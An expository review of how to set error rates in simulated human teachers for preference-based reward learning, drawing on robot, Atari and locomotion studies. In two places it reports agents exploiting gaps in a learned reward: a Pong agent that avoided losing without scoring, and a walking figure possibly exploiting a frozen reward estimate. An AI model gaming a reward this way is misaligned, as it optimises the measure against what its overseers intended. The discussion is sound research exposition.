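# Using small pilot studies to set the noise in simulated human feedback for reward learning

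## Learning rewards from people, and from simulated people

Reward learning infers a numerical measure of how good behavior is from people's feedback on it. Reinforcement learning, the standard way to train an AI system or robot by trial and error, needs such a measure, called a reward, to maximize. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives scrambling an egg and cleaning a table as tasks where it is unclear how to compute a suitable reward from a robot's sensors. People can still recognize a well-scrambled egg, so reward learning uses their judgments instead of a formula. These judgments can be ratings, corrections or demonstrations (*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models six forms), but the usual form is the comparison, in which a person judges which of two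 behaviors is better.

Collecting answers from people takes time and money, so most experiments use a program that answers in a person's place. Researchers then have to decide how often the program should be wrong, and they can estimate that rate from a small study with real people.

### A robot that serves drinks

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, had people teach a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, how to bring a customer a drink. The customer may want milk, orange juice or water, and the arm can carry the drink over or behind a pan on the stove, higher or lower, and faster or slower. The reward is a weighted sum of eight such features, so learning what a customer wants means finding eight weights. In the simplest version, the customer watches two videos and picks the better one.

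1. Show a pair. The software picks two videos and plays them side by side. It can pick at random, or it can look for pairs whose answer it cannot yet predict. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward estimates at once and asked about the pairs on which the estimates disagreed most, a method they call crude and which made things worse on some tasks.
2. Record the answer: left, right or equal. Christiano and colleagues also let people say that they could not compare the two clips, and threw those pairs away.
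3. Update the reward estimate. The software adjusts the weights until the recorded answers become as probable as it can make them, given some formula for how people choose.
4. Train the behavior to score well on the current estimate. For the drink robot this is only a search through 120 prepared movements. For an Atari game it is a long run of reinforcement learning.
5. Ask again, now with videos of the new behavior.

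People have to keep comparing examples of the agent's behavior throughout training, because that behavior changes. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the volleys went on indefinitely. The reward estimate learned from those early comparisons captured only part of what mattered, and the agent learned to exploit the gap.

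### Why researchers simulate the person

The cost of one training run is modest. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds per answer. A run needed several hundred to several thousand answers, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, while the computing cost about $25.

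However, research needs many runs. Wilde and colleagues compared two answer formats under three ways of choosing questions, with 284 simulated customers for each combination and 20 questions per customer, for a total of about 34,000 answers. Their two studies with real people, of 18 and 14 participants, collected 1,140. Christiano and colleagues averaged three or five runs per task when a program gave the answers, but made only one run per task when people did. With a single run, it is hard to tell whether a difference between two algorithms is due to luck.

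The program is a simulated teacher. The experimenter writes down a true reward, which for the drink robot means inventing a customer and fixing that customer's eight weights. The program computes the true reward of both videos and answers from it. If it always answers immediately and correctly, it is called an oracle. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used an oracle in most of its experiments because this allowed many simulations. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) also cites reproducibility. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, cites fairness, because every algorithm being compared can have exactly the same teacher. Real participants tire during a session and also get better at the task, so the second algorithm they teach has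 a more tired and more practised teacher than the first.

A simulated teacher also makes it possible to check the learned reward, because its true weights are known. Wilde and colleagues scored their simulations on "alignment", which measures how closely the learned weights point in the direction of the true ones, and "relative reward", which is the true reward of the robot's chosen movement as a share of the best possible. A real person's true weights are unknown, so in the studies with people the team instead measured how well the learned reward predicted ten further answers from the same person. They point out that this measure is weaker, because when someone's answers are very noisy, even a poor prediction lowers the score only slightly.

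An experimenter can corrupt the simulated answers and still score the result against the clean reward, as *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) does. Most work on robots has not done this. *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) reviewed 18 robot-learning papers, 13 from three leading conferences in 2020–2022 and five older or foundational ones added by hand. Three used only simulated feedback, ten used both simulated feedback and people, and five used only people. Most of the papers with a simulated teacher used one perfect oracle, and only one paper added a second teacher that was wrong 32.7% of the time. Yet 11 of the 18 acknowledged that people do not answer like oracles.

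The review covers only eighteen papers, five of them picked by hand, so it cannot give a precise rate for the field. It also stops before the most recent work. Still, it suggests that the usual problem was that researchers knew people err but had no measured error rate to put into the program.

### A formula for human error

Any such number needs a formula to sit in. The common one starts from the observation that people seldom confuse a very good option with a very bad one and often confuse two that are nearly alike. Let the reward gap be the true reward of video A minus that of video B. Then

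P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × reward gap))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. Reward-learning researchers also call it the Boltzmann or Boltzmann-rational model. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a widely used set of test tasks with simulated teachers, writes it as exp(β × reward of A) / [exp(β × reward of A) + exp(β × reward of B)]. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β × reward of A) gives the version above.

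The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss. As β grows without limit the teacher turns into an oracle. In between, errors become rarer as the gap widens. Suppose a customer's true reward gives 3 points for orange juice over milk, takes off 2 points for carrying the drink over the pan, and gives 0.2 points for a slightly quicker arm. With β = 1 the formula yields these error rates:

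| What differs between the two videos | Reward gap | Better video preferred | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly quicker arm | 0.2 | 55% | 45% |
| Behind the pan, not over it | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Juice behind the pan, against milk over it | 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

So this customer hardly ever lets the wrong drink over the pan pass, and is almost no help on the speed of the arm.

A value of β can only be interpreted alongside the scale of the rewards, because only the product of the two enters the formula. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, simulated people with β = 20, and each feature in their reward runs from 0 to 1. Even with β = 20, the error rate is 45% when the reward gap is 0.01, 12% when it is 0.1, and 0.7% when it is 0.25. In the drink example, where the gaps are 2 and 5, the same β would give a customer who almost never errs on the drink or the pan.

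*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) avoids the problem of scale by tuning β until about 95% of the simulated answers agree with the true reward. This agreement rate is easier to interpret than β alone, but the experimenters chose the target without measuring people. The rate also depends on the questions. The same customer agrees with the true reward 55% of the time on a set of pairs like the table's first row and over 99% of the time on pairs like its last.

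The formula also omits accidental wrong answers, which happen however obvious the right answer is, as well as delays and skipped questions. A simulated teacher can have a separate setting for each of these.

### One number, two jobs

A noise parameter, such as β, is any number that sets how often or how far answers depart from the true reward. It appears in two places in a simulated experiment, and readers of a paper can easily miss that the two values differ.

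The simulator's noise sets how often the simulated customer clicks on the wrong video. The learner's assumed noise is the value the learning algorithm uses in step 3 of the loop to determine how much evidence one click provides. An algorithm that assumes a high β treats a click on the left-hand video as near proof that the left one is better, while one that assumes a low β treats it as weak evidence and needs more clicks. When the customer is a real person, researchers can choose only the learner's assumed noise.

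Christiano and colleagues used different noise assumptions for the simulated rater and the learning algorithm. Their oracle never erred, but their algorithm assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random, because they expected human raters to make some mistakes however large the difference in reward. Lee and colleagues varied the noise between simulated teachers without giving the learning algorithm any information about it. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues generated answers with β = 20, a value they chose "based on empirical validation", and interpreted them with β fixed at 1. That mismatch may be harmless, because only the product of β and reward matters, and an algorithm that can freely scale its reward estimate can compensate by learning rewards 20 times as large. It can't do this if something else fixes the scale of the reward.

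A study can also measure one of the two values and guess the other, as Wilde and colleagues did. In their main format the customer moves a slider between −1 (strongly prefers one video) and 1 (strongly prefers the other). Their noise parameter, σ, is the typical size of a random error in the slider's position and is unrelated to β. Before the main studies they had three people answer 30 questions each, and chose the σ that best predicted answers left out of the fitting, which was 0.35. They gave that value to the learning algorithm for the studies with real participants. Their simulated customers, however, had σ = 0.1 in the main results, less than a third of the fitted value, and 0.3 in an appendix. Neither figure came from the three participants.

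In this case the damage looks small. At σ = 0.3 every method learned less well, but the slider still beat plain choices on alignment and relative reward. Its lead almost disappeared in the main driving simulation on the measure that doesn't require true weights. Readers can check this only because the team happened to try a second value close to the measured one.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) argues for fitting β to real answers, separately for each type of feedback, rather than assuming a constant, as earlier work typically had. The paper addresses the noise that the learner assumes, but the same reasoning applies to the simulator, arguably more strongly, because every conclusion drawn from a simulation depends on the simulator's answers.

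### From pilot to simulator

A pilot study is a small study that researchers run before the main experiment, here in order to estimate noise parameters. Pilot calibration means choosing a simulated teacher's settings so that its answers match those of the pilot's participants. For the drink robot the whole sequence would be:

1. Pilot. A few people watch pairs of videos and answer, and the researchers keep every answer along with the pair that prompted it.
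2. Fitted simulator. The researchers find the β, and any other settings, under which the program errs as often as the participants did, and on the same sort of pairs.
3. Large simulated experiment. Thousands of invented customers with those settings answer questions from each algorithm under comparison, and the true reward supplies the scores.
4. Final test with people. New participants teach the robot with the algorithm that came out ahead.

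The pilot is the cheap part. The one that Wilde and colleagues ran took 90 answers, against the 34,000 in their main simulation.

Published studies tend to cover only parts of this sequence. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues followed simulation with a study of 12 people, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) did the same with 8. Both cover the third and fourth stages but report no pilot to set the noise. Wilde and colleagues ran a pilot and a final test but did not use the pilot's number in the simulator. Huang and colleagues come closest to the first two stages. They recorded 22 people giving a robot arm positive and negative feedback, and estimated how often, how late and how accurately each person responded, in a form that can modify an oracle. However, their learning simulation used a different task, a taxi in a grid world, and tried a range of values for each setting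 instead of using the participants' values.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) applies a related but more ambitious method to language models. Its simulated teacher is a large reward model trained on real human feedback, which samples each answer according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Human data therefore influence both what the simulated person wants and how reliably the person reports it, which presumably takes far more answers than a pilot can collect. A pilot for the drink robot only has to measure how people err, because the experimenter still invents what the customers want.

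## What can go wrong when answers are assumed perfect

### The case for oracles

An oracle makes experiments quick and repeatable, and it also makes failures easier to diagnose. If an algorithm fails even though its teacher answered every comparison correctly, the fault lies with the algorithm. A researcher who only wants to know which of two algorithms is better may not need realistic scores. If human errors would lower both algorithms' scores by 20 points, testing with an oracle would overestimate both scores by that amount but still rank the algorithms correctly.

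That last argument works only if errors hurt rival algorithms about equally. Experiments can test this and measure how far off the scores are.

### A crowd against an oracle

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run, once with answers from people and once with answers from an oracle. Each policy (the learned rule for choosing movements) trained for 500,000 steps and used 1,000 labeled pairs of clips, 100 in each of ten rounds, with the last round at step 190,000. Fifty people judged each pair. They could choose either clip, call the two equal or say they could not tell, and the majority answer became the label. In all, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 answers.

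The oracle computed its answers from each task's hand-written reward, and the team used the same reward to score both versions. A score of 1 means the figure did as well as one trained directly on that reward. The scores below are averages over ten runs, with people's first and the oracle's second.

| Part of training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last feedback round | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
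| After the last feedback round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |
| All of training | 0.60 / 0.82 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.48 / 0.53 |

Until the last round, it made almost no difference whether people or the oracle answered. After that, the version taught by the oracle did better on every task. The gap was largest on standing, where the version taught by people hardly improved.

Metcalf and colleagues think that people could no longer guide the figure once most clips looked nearly right, so the reward learned from their answers missed the finer differences. Alternatively, the figure may have learned to exploit flaws in the reward estimate, which stopped changing after step 190,000 while the figure trained on it for another 310,000 steps. The Pong agent exploited such flaws when all its comparisons came at the start. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

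The first round allowed a cleaner test, because the figure had not yet learned any task and both teachers could judge exactly the same pairs. After one round of answers and 20,000 steps of training, the figure scored higher with people's answers than with the oracle's, at 0.66 versus 0.54 on standing, 0.87 versus 0.69 on walking, and 1.01 versus 0.96 on running.

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the perfect teacher's surprising loss to ties. At this stage the figure moves more or less at random, and people often called two clips equal. The oracle never did, because two computed rewards almost always differ by at least a tiny amount. A comparison records which clip is better but not by how much, so the oracle's answers made trivial differences look like real preferences to the learner.

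Lee and colleagues found something similar in 2021. On their hardest walking task, which used a four-legged robot, training worked better with a simulated teacher that marked near-equal pairs as ties than with the oracle. It also worked better with a teacher that skipped pairs in which neither clip was good. Other kinds of feedback can therefore lead to a higher score than an oracle's.

The number of disagreements was also a poor predictor of how much the score suffered. In the first round, the crowd's label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running, yet running had the smallest difference in score. Every tie called by the crowd counts as a mismatch, so these figures are not accuracy rates. A simulated teacher set to be wrong on 42% of running comparisons would therefore be much worse than the crowd.

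Discarding doubtful answers did not help much either. When the team trained only on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement between people, the scores were 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for a random selection. Only running scored slightly higher, at 1.08 compared with 1.01, and that difference was within the variation between runs. Perhaps people agree most on obvious pairs, from which the learner gains little.

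In closing, Metcalf and colleagues say they consider oracles good enough for developing algorithms and for testing which components matter. They expect conclusions drawn with oracles to carry over to people up to the final feedback round, but warn that this may not be true afterward.

### What a vote of fifty removes

Even this defense is narrower than it seems, because a crowd of fifty is not a typical teacher. If each person picks the better clip 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of fifty will be right more than 99% of the time. Someone teaching a drink robot at home has nobody to outvote their mistakes. The study therefore measures the crowd's ties and the errors that most people share, but provides little evidence about one person's random errors. With a single teacher, the oracle's advantage would probably have been larger.

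The scoring also makes the result harder to interpret. The oracle's answers and the final scores came from the same formula, so people lost points wherever their idea of good standing differed from the formula's, even if they taught exactly what they wanted. This may have happened, because participants agreed with each other more as the rounds went on. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Agreement would probably have fallen if people had simply lost the ability to tell good clips from better ones.

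But some of what people taught was wrong by any standard. The figure they trained to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once. So the gap of 0.35 on standing comes from both human error and disagreement with the formula, in unknown proportions.

The study shows how far an oracle's scores can be off. But it also used only one learning algorithm, so it cannot test the strongest argument for using an oracle, which was that it ranks algorithms correctly.

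### Wrong answers can reverse a ranking

In 2021 Lee and colleagues used simulated teachers to test two leading algorithms of the time on their B-Pref tasks. PrefPPO was an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. PEBBLE added a first phase in which the agent explores without feedback, so that the early clips show more varied behavior. Both algorithms did fairly well with teachers that gave only correct labels, including those that called ties or skipped questions. They often did poorly when the teacher could be wrong, whether at a flat error rate of 10% or through Bradley–Terry errors.

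Researchers have since designed algorithms to withstand wrong answers. One of them, introduced in *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), builds on PEBBLE. It ignores answers that look very improbable under the current reward estimate, and reverses the most improbable ones. The paper also tests MRN, an earlier algorithm designed to need fewer answers. Comparing MRN with PEBBLE is a fair test of the ranking argument because the RIME team proposed neither. The wrong-answer columns below show averages over flat error rates from 10% to 30%.

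| Task | PEBBLE, oracle | MRN, oracle | PEBBLE, wrong answers | MRN, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (score) | 877 | 914 | 692 | 537 |
| Quadruped (score) | 620 | 683 | 209 | 140 |
| Button Press (success) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 43% |
| Hammer (success) | 37% | 67% | 26% | 6% |

With an oracle, a simulated teacher that always answers correctly, MRN equals or beats PEBBLE on all four tasks. When the teacher makes mistakes, MRN does worse than PEBBLE on all four, and on two other tasks that were tested only with mistakes. A researcher who had used only an oracle would have recommended MRN, even though it copes worse with mistakes.

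Any single row could be luck, because the oracle scores average only five runs, and individual runs on Hammer varied by around 40 percentage points. The pattern is still believable, because an algorithm that gets more out of each answer plausibly depends more on that answer being right. Cheng and colleagues found that several algorithms designed to need less feedback kept up with PEBBLE when errors were few and fell behind as errors increased.

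RIME did better than all of these under wrong answers on five of the six tasks, but it still got worse as the error rate rose. With a fixed number of answers, its score on Walker fell from 909 at a 10% error rate to 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. At the same error rates, its success rate on Button Press fell from 99.9% to 92% and then 39%. Both fell most between 20% and 30%, so an experimenter who assumed a 20% error rate for people who actually err 30% of the time would badly overrate the algorithm.

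Doubling the number of answers at the 30% error rate brought Walker back up to 741 and Button Press to 80%. Tests with an oracle therefore also underestimate how much feedback will be needed.

Real people may err even more often than that. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a one-legged figure to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers were wrong when measured against a reward written by experts, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of these answers. If the errors had been spread evenly across easy and hard pairs, as they are in the simulations, this result would be surprising, because each answer would have contained almost no information. Probably the students erred mostly on close pairs, or the experts' reward did not quite match what the students were looking for.

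### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods can tolerate a fair amount of error, but not every kind. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) reversed 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels in existing sets of 100 to 500 human-labeled comparisons. Their own method, SARA, learns what the preferred clips have in common rather than trying to explain each comparison, so a few mislabeled clips have little effect.

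The ranking of the methods changed here too. On one dataset from a hopping figure, a method called DPPO scored 108 with the original labels and SARA scored 80. With 20% of the labels reversed, DPPO scored 29 and SARA scored 85. SARA's scores generally held steady up to 20%. At 40% they fell on most tasks, and on one of the two kitchen tasks SARA scored lowest of the four methods tested. Scores again varied a lot between runs. People supplied the original labels, so the "0%" condition already contained an unknown number of human errors.

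The same experiments show that behavior can stay good even when the learned reward is badly damaged. An older method, the Preference Transformer, scored 110 on data from a walking figure with the original labels. With 20% of the labels reversed, it still scored 109, but the correlation between its learned reward and the task's own reward fell from 0.50 to 0.11. The data included many examples of expert walking, so even a poor reward was probably enough to reproduce it. That reward would be of little use in a new setting without expert examples.

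An algorithm that tolerates one kind of error may not tolerate another. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME with errors that depend on the clips' content, instead of errors spread evenly over all pairs. In some of these settings RIME learned much worse, and an algorithm with no defense against errors beat it in most of them. Replacing the oracle with a made-up error rate can therefore also rank algorithms wrongly if the errors are of the wrong kind.

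### When the learner trusts answers too much

All these experiments varied the simulator's noise. The learner's assumed noise can be wrong too, and that affects real users directly.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* examines this in three propositions about a learner that assigns a probability to each candidate reward and updates these probabilities after each answer, using an assumed β.

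The first proposition states that if a person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting rewards, whatever β the learner assumes. The printed proof does not quite establish this, because a different reward with the same correct answers but wider gaps between the options would fit even better at any ordinary value of β. A weaker claim holds for comparisons and is enough for the argument. The true reward gives every correct answer a probability of at least one half, so a learner that assumes too low a β will not rule it out.

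According to the second proposition, the learner becomes more confident as its assumed β rises. As β grows without limit, the learner discards every reward under which the person's choice was not the best available.

According to the third proposition, when a person mistakenly picks the worse option, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β × reward gap). This probability therefore shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

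Take the customer who wants the drink carried behind the pan, with a reward gap of 2, and who accidentally clicks on the video where it goes over the pan. Under the true reward, the probability of this click is

1 / (1 + exp(2 × β))

which is 0.27 if the learner assumes β = 0.5, 0.12 if it assumes 1, and 0.002 if it assumes 3.

One improbable answer may not matter if the others are right, depending on what else could explain the answers. Suppose the customer answers ten such questions, each with a true gap of 2, and gets nine right, while some rival reward agrees with all ten answers but with a gap of only 0.2 each time. The support for each reward is the product of the probabilities of the ten answers under that reward.

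| Learner's assumed β | The wrong answer, under the true reward | All ten answers, under the true reward | All ten answers, under the rival | Better supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.016 | 0.0016 | True reward, 10 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.038 | 0.0025 | True reward, 15 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.0024 | 0.013 | Rival, 5 to 1 |

A person with β = 1.1 would make about one error in ten at this gap, so the learner that assumes β = 1 is nearly right. A learner that assumes β = 0.5 still infers the true reward, with a little less confidence, but one that assumes β = 3 infers the wrong reward. A learner that assumes every answer is perfect would give the true reward a probability of zero after the first error, and no number of later correct answers could raise that probability.

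Christiano and colleagues' algorithm prevents this by assuming a 10% chance that an answer is random, which keeps the probability of any wrong answer at 5% or more. In the example, the true reward then beats the rival by about 3 to 1 even at β = 3.

The example assumes a fixed reward scale, so the learner cannot make up for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards.

The simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* also fixed the scale. A robot crossed a grid of colored squares, and the reward gave each of four colors a value. The simulated person followed the Boltzmann formula exactly, so β was the only thing about the person that the learner could get wrong. One version of the learner assumed β = 1, another estimated β from 20 earlier answers, and a third was given the true value. Each then inferred the reward from five answers.

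When the simulated person was very noisy, the version that assumed β = 1 chose clearly worse routes than the other two, which performed almost identically. When the person was more reliable than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 reduced the reward very little. The paper therefore advises researchers who cannot estimate β well to guess low.

The paper's own results show two limits to this advice. First, guessing low made the estimated values of the colors less accurate, even though the robot still found good routes. This matters to anyone who wants the reward itself and not only the behavior. Second, a low guess did harm when the robot could choose between types of feedback. In one simulation, the person was very reliable at comparisons (β = 10) and very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for every type of feedback underestimated the reliability of comparisons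 and learned the reward much less well than one that chose its questions using the correct values.

### When small modeling errors stay small

No pilot study will give an exact β, and no real person follows the formula exactly. An estimate is therefore useful only if small errors in the model of the person lead to only small errors in the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine when this holds in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their results concern demonstrations, in which a person shows the behavior instead of comparing clips, but much of the reasoning also applies to comparisons.

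They measure the error in the human model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probability for each action matches the real person's and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more.

Their first result shows that a very small error in the assumed model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recorded demonstrations, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the reward's weights exceeds half its maximum possible value.

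The proof constructs such a person by altering the model only at the exact actions that appear in the recorded data. If the action is a steering angle, this person would strongly favor 14.2 degrees because that angle is in the recording, but not 14.1 or 14.3. These preferences are so narrow that they barely change the person's overall behavior, yet they affect all of the learner's evidence. Hong and colleagues say that real people are unlikely to behave like this.

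Their second result excludes such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward's weights, the plot must be a single dome that curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. In everyday terms, a customer who already prefers juice to milk should not switch to milk when juice becomes even more rewarding. If both the person and the model meet the condition, then on average over possible sets of demonstrations

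squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × divergence between model and person

where the divergence is an average over the situations that the person actually gets into. Halving the error in the human model then halves the limit on the error in the reward.

This is reassuring about the direction of the effect, but less so about its size. If c is small, the limit can be far above any error that matters. Limits on the divergence itself can be just as loose. Hong and colleagues derive one for shortsighted people from the discount factor, which sets how much weight later rewards keep. For a robot with five possible moves and rewards of at most 1, if the model assumes a factor of 0.90 when the person's is 0.89, their formula gives a limit of about 9. That is very large for such a small mistake, and the true divergence is surely far lower.

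Their experiments are more encouraging. In grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game, they simulated people who misjudge how the world works, who are shortsighted or who are still learning the game. In each case, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, many of whom underestimated gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the learner's model moved from a near-perfect player toward how these people actually played, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

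The test with real people was an easy one, however. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The "person" was one program trained to imitate all ten players, and the learner's model approached that same program. Nobody tested a model that was wrong about the players in a way the team had not built in.

The second result applies to comparisons only under further conditions. Two videos that differ only in the speed of the arm give no information about whether the customer likes juice, so the plot is flat in the direction of the juice preference, and c is zero. A similar guarantee is possible only if the questions together cover every feature of the reward.

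The divergence is still useful for comparing wrong values of β. For a customer with β = 1 and a reward gap of 2, the divergence is 0.07 if the learner assumes half the true β, 0.13 if it assumes double, and 0.35 if it assumes triple. Overestimating β is worse than underestimating it, as in the propositions about β, but the divergence is finite in all three cases. If the learner assumes that answers are perfect, the divergence is infinite for anyone who ever makes a mistake, and the second result then sets no limit on the error in the reward.

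## The kinds of error a simulated person can make

Before running a pilot, researchers have to decide which kinds of error their simulated teacher can make. A setting for a kind of error is worth adding only if researchers could estimate its value from what participants do.

### Inside a widely used simulated teacher

Researchers who simulate comparisons usually start with the program in B-Pref. Lee and colleagues gave it five settings, which it applies in a fixed order to each pair of clips.

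1. Skip. The program adds up the true reward of each clip. If even the better clip falls below a skip threshold, it gives no answer and the learner discards the pair. A customer might do this when both videos show the robot knocking over the pan.
2. Tie. If the reward gap is smaller than a tie threshold, the program answers "equal".
3. Choose. Otherwise it picks a clip with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which depend on β. A discount factor, γ, can shrink the weight of earlier moments in this step. Reward earned k steps before the end of the clip counts γ^k times as much as reward earned in the last step.
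4. Slip. With probability ε, the flat error rate, the program reverses the choice it has just made.

The discount models a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip. With γ = 0.9 and the 50-step clips that Lee and colleagues used for walking tasks, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight, and the first step counts less than 1% as much as the last.

| Setting | Value tested | What participants would do |
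|---|---|---|
| β | 1 | Err less often as the reward gap grows |
| ε | 0.1 | Err now and then even on obvious pairs |
| γ | 0.9 | Change their choice when a spill moves from the start of a video to its end |
| Skip threshold | 10% of an average clip's reward | Decline to answer when both videos are bad |
| Tie threshold | 10% of an average clip's reward | Answer "equal" when the videos are about as good as each other |

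Rewards have a different scale in every task, so Lee and colleagues set each of the two thresholds to 10% of what the agent currently earns in an average clip. If the agent earns 500 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, an average 50-step clip earns 25 points and the threshold is 2.5. Both thresholds therefore rise as the agent improves, and the teacher applies a stricter standard. Reward scale also matters for β, but they kept β at 1 in every task, so their "noisy" teacher errs more often in tasks where the rewards are small.

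The paper motivates each setting with a plausible human habit, but it doesn't base the 1, the 0.9 or the 10% on measurements of people. Its appendix lists ε as 0 for the teacher that is supposed to make mistakes. This is presumably a typo, since an ε of 0 would make that teacher an oracle.

Lee and colleagues also changed only one setting at a time. This isolates the effect of each departure from an oracle, but they acknowledge that one departure alone may not match a real person. A tired customer might forget the start of a video, occasionally click the wrong button and call close pairs equal in the same session. The program can combine settings, but the published results don't show whether the damage from each one adds together.

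The order of the steps adds three assumptions. The program never calls a tie by accident, and it never skips a question out of boredom. It also judges ties and skips on the whole clip, even if it neglects the beginning when choosing between clips. A pilot can check the first two assumptions if the screen has buttons for "equal" and "can't tell". Without an "equal" button, people who see no difference have to guess, and their guesses look like ordinary errors on close pairs.

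### The same error rate on different pairs

The two settings for wrong answers, β and ε, are easy to confuse because either can reproduce a participant's overall error rate. Suppose the drink robot's customer has β = 1 and answers 300 comparisons, 100 at each of three reward gaps. A second simulated customer has a flat error rate chosen to match the first customer's total number of errors.

| Reward gap | Expected errors with β = 1 | Expected errors with a flat rate of 19.2% |
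|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45 | 19 |
| 2 | 12 | 19 |
| 5 | 1 | 19 |
| All 300 pairs | 58 | 58 |

Researchers can tell these customers apart by their errors on obvious pairs, but not from a pilot that reports only "81% correct". On 20 pairs with a gap of 5, the customer with β = 1 has an 87% chance of making no errors, while the customer with the flat rate has about a 1% chance.

The distinction matters because the main experiment will not ask the same questions as the pilot. Many algorithms select pairs whose answer they can't yet predict, and those pairs tend to be close. In Lee and colleagues' tests on their four-legged walking task, methods that selected uncertain pairs got more ties from the teacher than random choice did. If an algorithm asked only about pairs with a gap of 0.2, the customer with β = 1 would be wrong 45% of the time and the other still 19%.

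Errors also differ in how much harm they do, because a wrong answer on an obvious pair misleads the learner about the reward more than a wrong answer on a close pair. Li and colleagues saw this when they used a small vision-language model (a language model that can also read images) as the teacher in CartPole, a task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. Nearly 46% of the model's answers were wrong, mostly on pairs of images that looked alike, and the agent still learned, scoring −201, where closer to zero is better. With the same share of errors spread evenly over all pairs, the agent failed completely, scoring −2,237. For a larger model with 7% wrong answers, evenly spread errors gave the better score, but that comparison rests on a single run.

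A person can of course make both kinds of error. If a simulated teacher uses β and ε together, its chance of a wrong answer is

ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + exp(β × reward gap))

With β = 1 and ε = 0.05, the simulated person chooses the lower-reward option 46% of the time when the reward gap is 0.2, 16% when it is 2, and 5.6% when it is 5. As the gap widens, the error due to β shrinks toward zero, so the total error rate approaches ε.

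Papers also describe the error floor in two ways that differ by a factor of two. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance of a random answer. A random answer is right half the time, so the chance of a reversed answer, ε, is 0.05. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* describes the same assumption as a 10% chance of a wrong label.

### Approving and disapproving

Some robots learn from approval instead of comparisons. A person watches the robot act and presses one button for good and another for bad. The oracle is usually a fully trained agent that approves an action if it would have done the same and disapproves of every other action.

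Huang and colleagues used five settings to describe how people depart from such an oracle, and later measured these settings in a study with participants. A person may press several times during one action, so the team took the majority of the presses made between the start of the action and one second after its end. If there were no presses or a tie, the action received no feedback.

| Setting | How the team measured it | What would reveal it |
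|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of actions that receive feedback | Actions that pass without a press |
| Delay | Average time from the start of the latest action to the press | Time stamps |
| Accuracy | Share of all actions that receive correct feedback | Presses that contradict the trained agent |
| Strictness | How highly approved actions rank among the possible ones, and how low disapproved actions rank | The response to a good action that is not the best |
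| Bias | 0.5 + half of (share of actions approved − share that were optimal) | More approvals, or fewer, than the robot earned |

These definitions overlap, which can mislead anyone who copies measured values into a simulator. Accuracy is the number of correct responses divided by the number of all actions, so a missing response counts as not correct, although a sentence below the formula describes accuracy as applying to each feedback provided. A teacher who responds to 60% of actions and is always right therefore has a frequency of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.6. If an experimenter set a simulator to respond 60% of the time and to be right in 60% of those responses, only 36% of actions would receive correct feedback. Dividing accuracy by frequency solves the problem, because it gives the share of the person's responses that were correct.

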